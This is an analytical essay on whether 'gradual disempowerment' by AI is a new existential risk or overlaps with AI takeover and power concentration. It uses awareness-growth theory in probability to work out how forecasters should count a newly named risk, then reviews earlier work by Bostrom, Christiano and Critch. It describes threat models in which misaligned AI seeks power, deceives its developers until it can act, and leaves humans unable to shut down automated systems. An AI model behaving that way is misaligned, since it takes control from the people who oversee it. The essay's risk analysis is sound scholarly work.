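# Is Gradual Disempowerment a New AI Risk or a New Name for Known Ones?

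## What is gradual disempowerment, and which AI risks was it set beside?

Gradual disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own affairs through step-by-step replacement by artificial intelligence. Companies, governments and ordinary people hand one task after another to AI systems that do the work better or more cheaply, until the economy, culture and the state can run without people and people can no longer influence them. This can happen without an AI system revolting or anyone staging a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument under that name in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main venues for AI research, published their shorter version, *Position*. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

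"Gradual Disempowerment" classes the outcome it describes as an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers were already considering other AI catastrophes of that size, chiefly AI systems seizing control. It is disputed whether gradual disempowerment is an additional danger or mostly a new description of futures that those catastrophes already cover.

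### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

The argument starts from the premise that large social systems such as markets and governments serve people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues call such a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. They think these systems stay aligned because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. For example, someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and the buyer can pay because the buyer also does work that somebody wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate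 how much economies and states depend on human participation because nobody has ever seen one without it.

AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which calculations are worth doing. If AI systems can do that part too, across nearly all mental work, people would have no obvious other work to move to.

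Competition can lead people to hand control to AI even when they would rather not. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to tackle large problems, illustrates this in *Gradual disempowerment*. In its example, a financial firm adopts AI traders that beat the human ones. The firm makes money and doesn't feel disempowered, and its rivals copy it. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI advisers, and the share price falls because the advisers had the better strategy. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, gave a starker example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Once machines operate better than surgeons do, a hospital that puts a human in charge of an operation will look irresponsible, however much people like human surgeons.

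Kulveit and colleagues add less visible pressures to replace human workers with AI. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but they face hardly any comparable requirements for AI systems. Firms and students also stop investing in a skill when they expect machines to take it over, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes the machines even more attractive.

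Replacing people with AI then weakens both supports that kept the system serving them. Workers have little leverage in a strike when software can do their jobs, and consumers without wages have little to spend. The paper also predicts problems wherever a system already rewards something harmful, because AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. For example, media companies already test their content to make it more addictive, and an AI system could search for psychological weak points much faster.

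### A state that lives on AI profits

The chain of cause and effect is clearest in the case of the state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a selfish reason to educate them and, because it needs their cooperation, to give them some say. If AI systems did most of the work, the revenue would come from the profits they generate. Spending on people's skills would no longer pay for itself, and the government would have less to lose by ignoring citizens' wishes.

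The need for human soldiers and police used to be a last check on a government like that. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow whoever gave it. Automated forces take away much of that discretion, and better surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it grows.

Citizens who have lost their wages need an income, and the natural remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this deals with the poverty but leaves citizens dependent on the state for money, when the state used to depend on them. If the state later stops serving them, they have less to bargain with than before.

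There is some evidence for one part of this chain, the link between taxation and accountability. The paper cites "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or other rents and tend to be more independent of their citizens than states that tax them. This is only a partial test, because an oil state still staffs its ministries and army with people. The authors stress that the systems in every historical case, however brutal, still relied on humans. Historical cases are therefore evidence of what happens when one tie between a state and its people weakens, but we can only extrapolate from them to what happens when nearly all the ties disappear at once.

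The authors doubt that the systems would keep each other in check, with voters restraining companies and laws protecting culture, because influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. Losses in one domain can then cause losses in the others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a similar motive to fight regulation, and each success would leave them richer and better placed for the next fight.

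Gradual disempowerment could also happen through culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This roughly limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be, but the limit weakens if AI systems come to create, spread and respond to culture themselves. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. But the harm was small, and Sydney is a weak precedent for a culture that runs without humans, since they did much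 of the spreading.

If this goes far enough, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes. The paper argues that the loss would be effectively irreversible, because people would have lost the means they normally use to correct mistakes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay well off but have less and less influence, or absolute, where they can no longer secure basic needs.

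A relatively disempowered population might live through an economic boom. People could draw income from shares, redistribution or a universal basic income, and by the usual measures be better off than ever. But a growing part of the economy would go into projects such as vast computing infrastructure, for purposes that no person chose. Government could look good too, with less crime and more efficient services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within the states around them.

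Absolute disempowerment happens when AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or when supply chains for human necessities are no longer worth maintaining. Anything made mainly of machine thinking, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could be cheap and plentiful, while food or housing might be unaffordable. The law could become too complex for anyone to follow without a machine's help, and the state could treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage. In the extreme case, the authors think human extinction is plausible, because keeping billions of people alive takes a large share of the world's resources.

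The authors count even the comfortable version as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals it chose. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management, and that a reader might reasonably deny that such a future is an existential catastrophe. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same future and still report very different chances of catastrophe, because only one of them counts relative disempowerment as one.

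### Takeover, power concentration and intent alignment

When Kulveit and colleagues introduced gradual disempowerment, they compared it with two scenarios that dominated discussion at the time. One was deliberate misuse of AI, for instance in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and the other was a sudden seizure of control by AI systems. Debate over whether gradual disempowerment is a new risk has since focused on how it compares with an AI seizure of control and with the concentration of power among a few humans, which the paper mentions only briefly.

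In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seek power and take control from people. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) sets out the standard argument that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system whose goals differ from ours has a reason to disempower us. In the familiar versions, the system takes over abruptly, perhaps after a period of deceiving its developers.

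Power concentration means that a small group of people ends up with nearly all power, through a deliberate grab or through drift. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes grabs such as a military coup by someone with enough automated forces not to need human soldiers. It also describes drift, in which the owners of AI grow rich enough to bypass existing institutions while everyone else becomes less able to see what is happening and organise against it.

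These two routes differ largely in whether the AI systems do as they are told, which is usually called intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned when it tries to do what the person or organisation it serves wants. Christiano (2018) gave this definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, and he called it "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The term describes a system's motive rather than its skill, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what that person wanted.

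AI takeover requires a failure of intent alignment, but power concentration does not, and neither does gradual disempowerment, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Perfectly obedient systems may even help concentrate power, since they make whoever commands them stronger. In gradual disempowerment, a bank's trading system and every other system in the economy can do just what their operators ask while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people need. The word "aligned" needs care here because Kulveit and colleagues apply it to whole societies as well as to single machines, and they hold that aligning the machines would not ensure that societies are aligned.

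### Why it matters whether the scenario is new

Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as an "alternative scenario" to takeover and misuse, one that calls for different research and policies, though they acknowledge that earlier writers had described slow losses of control under other names. Tom Davidson, who has researched AI-enabled coups, denied in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that it is "an important sui generis risk", meaning an important risk of its own kind. He finds the idea useful for thinking about misalignment and power concentration because, in his view, the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or leave some humans in charge. Jan Kulveit rejected both halves of that claim in a reply to Davidson's post.

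Whether gradual disempowerment is a new risk or a new name for known ones matters because people keep lists of risks and add them up. 80,000 Hours has separate entries for power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment in its list of pressing problems. Jay Chooi, who heads a company that evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment was at "the very top of my list" (Landymore, 2026, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*).

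Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of AI takeover at 10% and of catastrophic power concentration at 5%, then reads about gradual disempowerment and adds another 5%, for a total of 20%. That total is correct only if no future counts as more than one of these risks, and some do. The 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration describes the same chain of events as the tax example above, in which AI companies come to supply most of the government's revenue and the government loses its selfish reason to look after its citizens. If a few officials and owners remain in control at the end, that future was already included in the 5% for power concentration, so counting it again as gradual disempowerment inflates the total. The overlap does little harm in a catalogue meant to help people choose a career, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it finds gradual disempowerment hard to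 separate from the risk of power-seeking AI.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Another person hears that the scenario is nothing new and keeps the old total of 15%. But perhaps the 10% was the estimated chance that AI systems scheme against their developers, and the 5% was the estimated chance of a coup. Then neither figure includes a future in which no human ends up in control even though no AI schemed and nobody seized power, so 15% is too low.

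## What would it mean for a newly named scenario to add risk?

When people consider a possibility for the first time, they need to know how to revise their beliefs without counting a future twice or leaving one out. Philosophers and economists call considering a new possibility "awareness growth" and distinguish it from learning that something is true. They disagree about the right rule for revising beliefs in this case, and they mostly argue over everyday examples such as films and coins. But their work turns a vague dispute about whether a risk is "new" into a question about where its probability comes from.

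### Why ordinary updating needs a complete list

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability and change with evidence by a rule that philosophers call conditionalisation. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022), illustrates it with someone guessing at the politics of a friend, Jan. This person gives a credence of 3/12 to Jan being a liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative, and then learns that Jan isn't a conservative. The conservative share disappears and the other two grow in proportion until they add up to 1, which makes them 3/5 and 2/5. In general, after learning A, the new credence in any claim B is

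P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Now suppose the person learns nothing about Jan but acquires the concept of a leftist and realises that Jan might be one. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it updates credences the person already has, and the person had none in "Jan is a leftist". Conditionalisation can rule out possibilities and redistribute their credence among the rest, but here the person has a new possibility to consider.

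Some philosophers think any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. They can avoid the problem by ignoring their old credences and working out what the evidence supports now that the list of scenarios is longer. Everyone else needs a rule that relates their new credences to their old ones.

### Refinement, expansion and the catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), distinguish two ways a list of possibilities can grow. In their example, you are deciding whether to visit a cinema that shows one foreign film a night. You think the film will be in French or German, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Then you remember that your French and German are poor, so it matters whether the dialogue is easy or hard. This splits each of the four possibilities in two, which is called refinement. If you instead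 realize that the film could be a drama, you add a possibility that none of the four covered, which is called expansion.

A more cautious filmgoer might have allowed from the start for "some other kind of film". Philosophers call this a catch-all, meaning the share of credence kept for possibilities nobody has listed. Drama was already part of this filmgoer's catch-all, so thinking of it only splits the catch-all into drama and whatever is still unlisted.

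### Four places the probability can come from

Suppose a forecaster who has never heard of gradual disempowerment gives a credence of 0.15 to AI takeover, 0.05 to power concentration, 0.05 to a catch-all category of "other catastrophe", and 0.75 to no catastrophe. The categories don't overlap, so the total for catastrophe is 0.25. The forecaster then reads the argument for gradual disempowerment and finds it plausible. At least four things could happen to the numbers.

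The forecaster might notice that some futures already listed under takeover and power concentration unfold gradually, and move them to a new heading, gradual disempowerment. If 0.04 comes from takeover and 0.02 from power concentration, the new heading has a credence of 0.06, but the total is still 0.25.

Or the forecaster might already have had a catch-all for unlisted ways things could go badly wrong, and now recognise this scenario as one of them. If the forecaster moves 0.04 from the catch-all to this scenario, the total again stays at 0.25.

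A third forecaster might have assumed that a future without an AI revolt or a coup would turn out fine. The argument undermines that assumption, so the forecaster moves 0.10 of probability out of "no catastrophe", which raises the total probability of catastrophe to 0.35.

Finally, the forecaster might decide that gradual disempowerment is a path to takeover rather than a separate outcome, because misaligned systems can more easily seize a society that has handed most of its work to AI. The forecaster then moves probability from "no catastrophe" to takeover, which raises takeover to 0.20 and the total probability of catastrophe to 0.30.

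| | Before | Old risks renamed | Taken from the catch-all | Taken from "no catastrophe" | Takeover more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Power concentration | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gradual disempowerment | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | – |
| Other catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No catastrophe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
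| **Total for catastrophe** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.35** | **0.30** |

A real forecaster could do several of these at once, but the table separates how probable gradual disempowerment is from how much it adds to the total risk. A forecaster could give it a credence of 0.06 without raising the total, or raise the total by 0.05 because of it without listing it separately. When Tom Davidson denies that gradual disempowerment is a distinct kind of risk, he is in effect saying that its probability belongs under the old headings. That leaves open whether the argument for it should raise our estimates of those old risks.

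### Reverse Bayesianism

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Take any two incompatible possibilities, A and B, that a person already considered and gave some credence. If P stands for the credences before the discovery and P⁺ for the credences after it, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Someone who thought Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a centrist should still think so after realising that Jan might be a leftist. The name comes from the contrast with ordinary updating, or conditionalisation, which removes a possibility and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. This rule lowers the probabilities of the old possibilities in proportion to make room for a new one.

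Karni and Vierø derive the rule from how people choose between bets. They assume that a person ranks bets by expected utility both before and after the discovery, and that the discovery does not change the ranking of two bets that pay the same if the new possibility comes true. If you would rather bet on Jan being a liberal than a centrist, learning that Jan might be a leftist should make no difference, because you would lose either bet in that case. If no such preference changes, the ratios can't change either. They prove a similar result for refinement, where an old possibility splits into several and its credence is divided among them. The old possibilities still cover everything, so if their ratios stay the same, their credences do too.

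Suppose the forecaster treats gradual disempowerment as an expansion and gives it a credence of 0.10. Every other credence shrinks by a tenth. Takeover falls to 0.135, power concentration and other catastrophe to 0.045 each, and "no catastrophe" to 0.675. The total for catastrophe rises from 0.25 to 0.325. That is an increase of 0.075 rather than the full 0.10, because a quarter of the new credence came from catastrophes the forecaster had already counted.

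More generally, if the old total is T and the new catastrophe gets a credence of q, the new total is T + q(1 − T). The same discovery therefore raises an optimist's total more. If q is 0.10, it adds 0.098 to a total of 0.02 but only 0.01 to a total of 0.90. If the forecaster instead gave a credence of 0.10 to a newly imagined way for things to go well, the total would fall from 0.25 to 0.225.

But reverse Bayesianism does not determine q. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a matching gap, since it gives rules for revising starting credences but not for choosing them. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the forecaster still has to find q, because the size of the increase depends on it.

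### "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" already cover everything

The calculation that gave 0.325 also rests on the doubtful assumption that the new scenario lies outside the old possibilities, so that they must shrink to make room for it. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" already cover every outcome. If a future in which people permanently lose their influence counts as a catastrophe but fits neither takeover nor power concentration, it was already part of "other catastrophe", even if the forecaster never thought of it.

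Formally, then, any new scenario is a refinement of the old possibilities. Before the discovery, the forecaster thought "no catastrophe" three times as likely as "catastrophe". If the forecaster keeps that ratio, the total probability of catastrophe stays at 0.25, however much of it goes to gradual disempowerment. Keeping the old ratios can give either 0.325 or 0.25, depending on which old possibilities the forecaster applies the rule to.

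The total can rise only if the forecaster had judged "no catastrophe" too likely, so raising it requires a reason to think they made that mistake. The mistake would be easy to make. Hardly anyone arrives at a figure like 0.75 by considering every way the future could go. The forecaster more likely thought about takeovers, coups and a few other disasters, estimated the chance that none of them would happen, and used that as the probability of "no catastrophe". But the probability of no catastrophe should be lower than that estimate, because a disaster the forecaster didn't consider could still happen. The 0.05 for other catastrophe was supposed to cover such disasters, and it may have been too small.

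Steele and Stefánsson's statement of reverse Bayesianism allows this kind of correction. They apply the rule only to what they call basic propositions, simple claims that contain no logical words such as "not". If it applied to both a claim and its negation, neither credence could change when someone became aware of a new possibility. Oddly, this restriction means the result can depend on which claims a person treats as basic. They accept this because they think a person's basic claims are part of what it is to be aware of some possibilities and not others. For example, someone could follow the rule to a higher total if their basic claims were "takeover", "coup" and "business as usual", but not if they were "good outcome" and "bad outcome".

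### The singer and the coin

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) shows how serious this problem is with two cases that have the same structure but need opposite answers.

Suppose you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. You would naturally still think the landlord and Bob equally likely, but lower your credence in each a little. Because your credence in the landlord is now below 0.5, your credence that a tenant is singing rises above 0.5.

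In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and "lion" a credence of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Your credence in tails should stay at 0.5, and only "lion" should fall. If you reasoned as you did about the singer, you would lower heads along with "lion" and conclude that a fair coin favours tails because of its engravings.

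Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism gets both cases wrong. "Bob" and "a tenant" started out equal, so they would have to stay equal, which leaves a credence of zero for the other tenant. Steele and Stefánsson later limited the rule to pairs of claims for which the new possibility is irrelevant as evidence. That would permit the right answer about the singer, but it fails for the coin. Heads and "lion" are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so by their definition Stonehenge is irrelevant to the comparison, and heads and "lion" have to stay equal. Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could work, because the two cases have the same form.

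The obvious difference between them is where the 0.5 came from. You based your credence in "a tenant" on the one tenant you knew about, but your credence in "lion" on your credence in tails, which came from the symmetry of the coin. A forecaster can estimate the risk of catastrophe in either way. If the forecaster estimated takeover, power concentration and other catastrophe separately and then added them up, a further route to catastrophe should raise the total, just as a further tenant raises the chance that a tenant is singing. But if the forecaster started from an overall figure of 0.25, based on a general view about how badly great upheavals tend to go, and then divided it among the routes, the new route should take its share from the old ones, as Stonehenge does from the lion. You can't tell from the numbers alone which method the forecaster used.

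Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts something that makes it clear there is another tenant. You will be only mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you have stayed there many times and neither friend has ever mentioned anyone else. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so Mahtani concludes that some attitude you already had must explain the difference. That attitude might have shown up in the bets you would have been willing to take.

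One rough test is therefore to ask how surprised a forecaster would have been, before coming across the idea, to hear that people would one day lose all influence without an AI rebellion or a coup. Someone who would have been only mildly surprised probably gave it some credence already, perhaps in the catch-all, while someone who would have been astonished probably didn't. This is hard to judge honestly once the idea is familiar.

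Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a more constructive lesson from the same cases. He splits awareness growth into two stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to cover it. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can even state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. For the forecaster, the first stage means settling whether gradual disempowerment is a separate possibility from takeover and power concentration or falls within them, and it is no use arguing about probability ratios until that is clear.

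### When a new possibility is evidence about old ones

Takeover became more likely in the last column of the table, while the probability of power concentration stayed the same. This violates reverse Bayesianism because it changes the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson think such changes can be rational.

In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, your partner says she is working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had never occurred to you. You had favored the affair only because you had no better explanation, and the party would explain what you saw. An affair now seems less likely relative to the two of them simply being good friends. Steele and Stefánsson find the same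 pattern in the history of science. Once physicists learned of and accepted special relativity, they changed their relative confidence in claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

Refinement can have this effect too. In the cinema example, if you think the owner is rather simple-minded, you will expect easy dialogue once it occurs to you that the dialogue could be easy or hard. If you also associate easy dialogue with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely than before. Merely drawing a new distinction has changed the relative likelihood of two old possibilities.

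A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that this is just belated reasoning and you should have expected a simple film all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have drawn that conclusion earlier, because you lacked the idea that connects the owner to the genre.

Another defence is to split the change into two steps. You first become aware of the new possibility with all the ratios intact, then learn something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial, since it is hard to say what you learn in the second step. I think they are right about a thought that occurs to someone outside a cinema, but many new possibilities come with a long argument and a good deal of history. A person who reads about gradual disempowerment also reads about oil states and tax revenue, and those facts may be new to them as well. It then makes sense to ask how much of the change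 comes from the facts and how much from the idea.

Karni later loosened the original theory with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), allowing a discovery to rule out possibilities that a person had previously taken seriously. This helps with discoveries that refute an old belief, but the surprise party makes an affair less likely without ruling it out.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for which credences to hold fixed when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. The ratios between the old credences should stay the same if the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare, but the forecaster has to judge case by case whether it does. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, a total of 0.325 is at most a starting point, and a good argument about takeover or power concentration can change it.

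### Can anyone put a number on "something else"?

If the forecaster's catch-all was the right size, the probability of gradual disempowerment can come out of it, and the total risk need not change. Many philosophers doubt that a catch-all can have a right size. Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of its probability, and Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could choose a number for possibilities they know nothing about. Steele and Stefánsson even doubt that a catch-all makes sense from the forecaster's own point of view, since understanding "everything else" seems to require some grasp of everything.

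De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can know a lot about a possibility without knowing what it is. Someone with a wrapped book may be able to think only of novels and poetry, but if the friend who gave it loves experimental writing, "something else" may be the best guess. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later turned out to be false has good reason to expect that the true theory is one nobody has thought of yet. Possibilities that people fully understand can be just as hard to weigh, since the person with the book may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than a volume of poems.

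De Canson concludes that the standard Bayesian picture can handle awareness growth without additions. Any possibility missing from a person's list is already covered by "something else", so awareness growth is always refinement. The person learns to tell apart possibilities they had lumped together, as when someone first distinguishes short stories from other books that are neither novels nor poetry.

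The hardest case for this view is someone who is convinced that all books are novels or poetry, and so has no "something else" to split. De Canson treats this as part of an older problem, which is that standard Bayesianism requires people to see every logical relation between their beliefs, and nobody does. That may be a fair defense of the theory, but a forecaster who equates "no takeover and no coup" with "no catastrophe" makes this kind of error. De Canson explains how to describe the correction but leaves open how large it should be.

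There is also a limit on how often a forecaster can expect to make such corrections. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and show how their choices can reveal how likely they think such a discovery is. In a talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson argued that rationality hardly constrains how people respond to awareness growth once it happens, but puts surprisingly strict constraints on how they can expect to respond to growth they see coming.

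The Weak Reflection Principle, which Pettigrew discusses, requires your present credence in a claim to be a weighted average of the credences you might end up with if you follow your plan for responding to what you discover. If it isn't, you will accept some bets now and others later that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster, now at 0.25, expects to encounter new scenarios and expects each to raise the total to 0.30 or 0.35. No average of those numbers is 0.25, so the forecaster should already have a higher total. Nobody can consistently plan to add a bit of risk for every newly named scenario unless they also expect some discoveries, such as new ways for things to go well, to lower the total.

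Pettigrew points out that the principle is too weak to settle whether any particular change was reasonable, because a person who raises the total by an absurd amount after one discovery can always balance it with an equally absurd plan to lower the total after some other discovery.

### Starting again with a longer list

Pettigrew rejects reverse Bayesianism, and his counterexample is a plain case of refinement. Suppose you know nothing relevant about Jan or about how common different political views are, so you give a credence of 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. You might reason that you would have divided your credence equally among four views if you had known this at the start, so you now give each a credence of 1/4. This raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from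 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable.

This reasoning is less convincing if we continue the example. If someone tells you that there are really eight kinds of liberal, the same reasoning gives ten equal views and a credence of 8/10 that Jan is a liberal, although you have learned nothing about Jan. Anyone who estimated the probability of catastrophe this way could raise it as far as they liked by subdividing the disasters. Pettigrew anticipates the objection that kinds of liberal are mere subcategories, and replies that, in politics at least, we can tell little about how common views are from which ones count as main categories. That may excuse counting the possibilities when someone knows nothing else, but a forecaster usually has some evidence about how likely the outcomes are and should use that instead.

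Pettigrew also has a more general reason for rejecting strict rules. He examines what six arguments for conditionalisation imply when a person's awareness grows. Two imply nothing, and two imply only the Weak Reflection Principle. The other two imply that, under refinement, credences in the old possibilities should not change. But both rely on evaluating the new credences by the old ones, so they are convincing only while the person still trusts the old ones.

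A new possibility can destroy that trust. Suppose you had given liberal, centrist and conservative 1/3 each before it occurred to you that Jan might be a leftist. You would then pay £1 for each of three bets, which pay £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative respectively. If Jan is any of these, you break even, but if Jan is a leftist, you lose £3. Once you see that you can't come out ahead, you have a reason to replace the old credences.

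According to Pettigrew, people typically stop trusting their old credences when they realise that the same evidence would have led them to different ones if they had known of the new possibility from the start. Usually this affects only related beliefs. Learning that Jan might be a leftist can make you doubt your beliefs about Jan's politics, but it gives you no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

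The forecaster can also ask whether someone with the same evidence, who had listed gradual disempowerment from the start, would still have given "no catastrophe" a probability of 0.75. If so, the total should stay at 0.25, and the new scenario's share has to come from the old risks or the catch-all. If that person would have given it 0.65, the total should be 0.35. The answer depends on what the old estimates already covered and how likely the futures they missed are. The forecaster also needs to be careful, because people tend to judge an event more probable once someone spells out its parts, and a longer list could raise the total for that reason alone.

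## Had earlier writers and forecasters already counted it?

Other researchers had been describing slow losses of human control for more than twenty years when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in 2025. Someone who knew those descriptions may already have included gradual disempowerment in their estimate of AI risk. If so, reading about it under a new name should not change that estimate. But this holds only if the earlier writers described the same scenario and the estimates made at the time covered it.

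### Slow catastrophes before 2025

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an early list of threats to humanity's whole future, sorted into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much further. In a "shriek", it develops into something very narrow, such as a world that reflects only the values of whoever controlled the first superintelligent machine. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably away from the things we value.

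Competition drives Bostrom's main whimper. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people. Some would put everything into growth, while others would spend part of their resources on unprofitable activities that Bostrom calls "hobbies". These hobbyists would keep what they had if property rights held, but their share of the total would shrink. If property rights failed, they would probably die out. This is close to the later distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. Bostrom was unsure whether the milder outcome would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. He also noted that a society that subsidised its hobbyists would fall behind societies that didn't, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect of companies that keep their human staff.

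But the losers in Bostrom's story are inhabitants of a posthuman world, and he says little about how today's workers and voters would lose their influence. He thought this whimper had a significant probability but gave no number for it. His only figure, no less than 25%, was for all existential risks together, including nuclear war and asteroids. Each of his four groups of risks has a catch-all for "something unforeseen", so the total could include gradual disempowerment, but nobody can tell how much of it does.

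Paul Christiano came much closer to the 2025 scenario in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes AI making it far easier to pursue goals people can measure than goals they care about. A police force can bring down reported crime by preventing crimes, but also by suppressing complaints. Companies raise profits by manipulating their customers. Investors own shares in ever more profitable firms, while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. People grow richer for a while, and any state that tries to slow down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, but they eventually "lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory".

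The second half is more violent. Some AI systems come to seek influence, and they behave well as long as that helps them get it. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, and people quickly lose control altogether. Christiano treated both halves as results of failing to solve intent alignment. He didn't give a probability for either, and he said none of the concerns was new.

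Kulveit and colleagues cited Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. In an online discussion of their paper, a reader objected that the second half of Christiano's piece is about a sudden loss of control. The reader has the stronger case. Christiano rejected the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, but he still thought people might suddenly lose control to systems they already knew to be powerful. The mistake matters here because it obscures how his readers might have counted the risk. In 2019, someone could have accepted every step of Christiano's slow decline and recorded its probability under AI takeover, since his story may end that way.

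### An economy that runs without people

Two years later Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a set of stories in which competition between companies gradually removes people from the economy. In the main story, companies adopt software that first helps managers and soon does their work. Firms that automate more can close deals faster, so the rest have to follow. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and robotics begin trading mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Most of their workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. The low prices make it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because American antitrust cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. Board members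 can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, nobody can shut the companies down, and they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch then changed the details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves, whereas in the first version companies bypassed them. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives the process regardless of who takes each step. He filed the stories under "multipolar failure", a failure in a world with many powerful actors and no single dominant one. The stories include no probabilities, though Critch published figures for a similar route in 2024. He also named forerunners, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who had coined the term "ascended economy" in 2016 for a network of companies that operates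 without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values.

The production web reappeared in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies AI risks by who is responsible for the harm. Five of its six types depend on what an AI system's creators intended or expected. The production web belongs to the other type, "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group built the technology that does the damage. Critch and Russell wrote that this type also serves as a hedge in case the other five miss something, which makes it partly a catch-all. They wrote that all of humanity could become disempowered, and compared people who depend on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest other food and end up guarding the trees.

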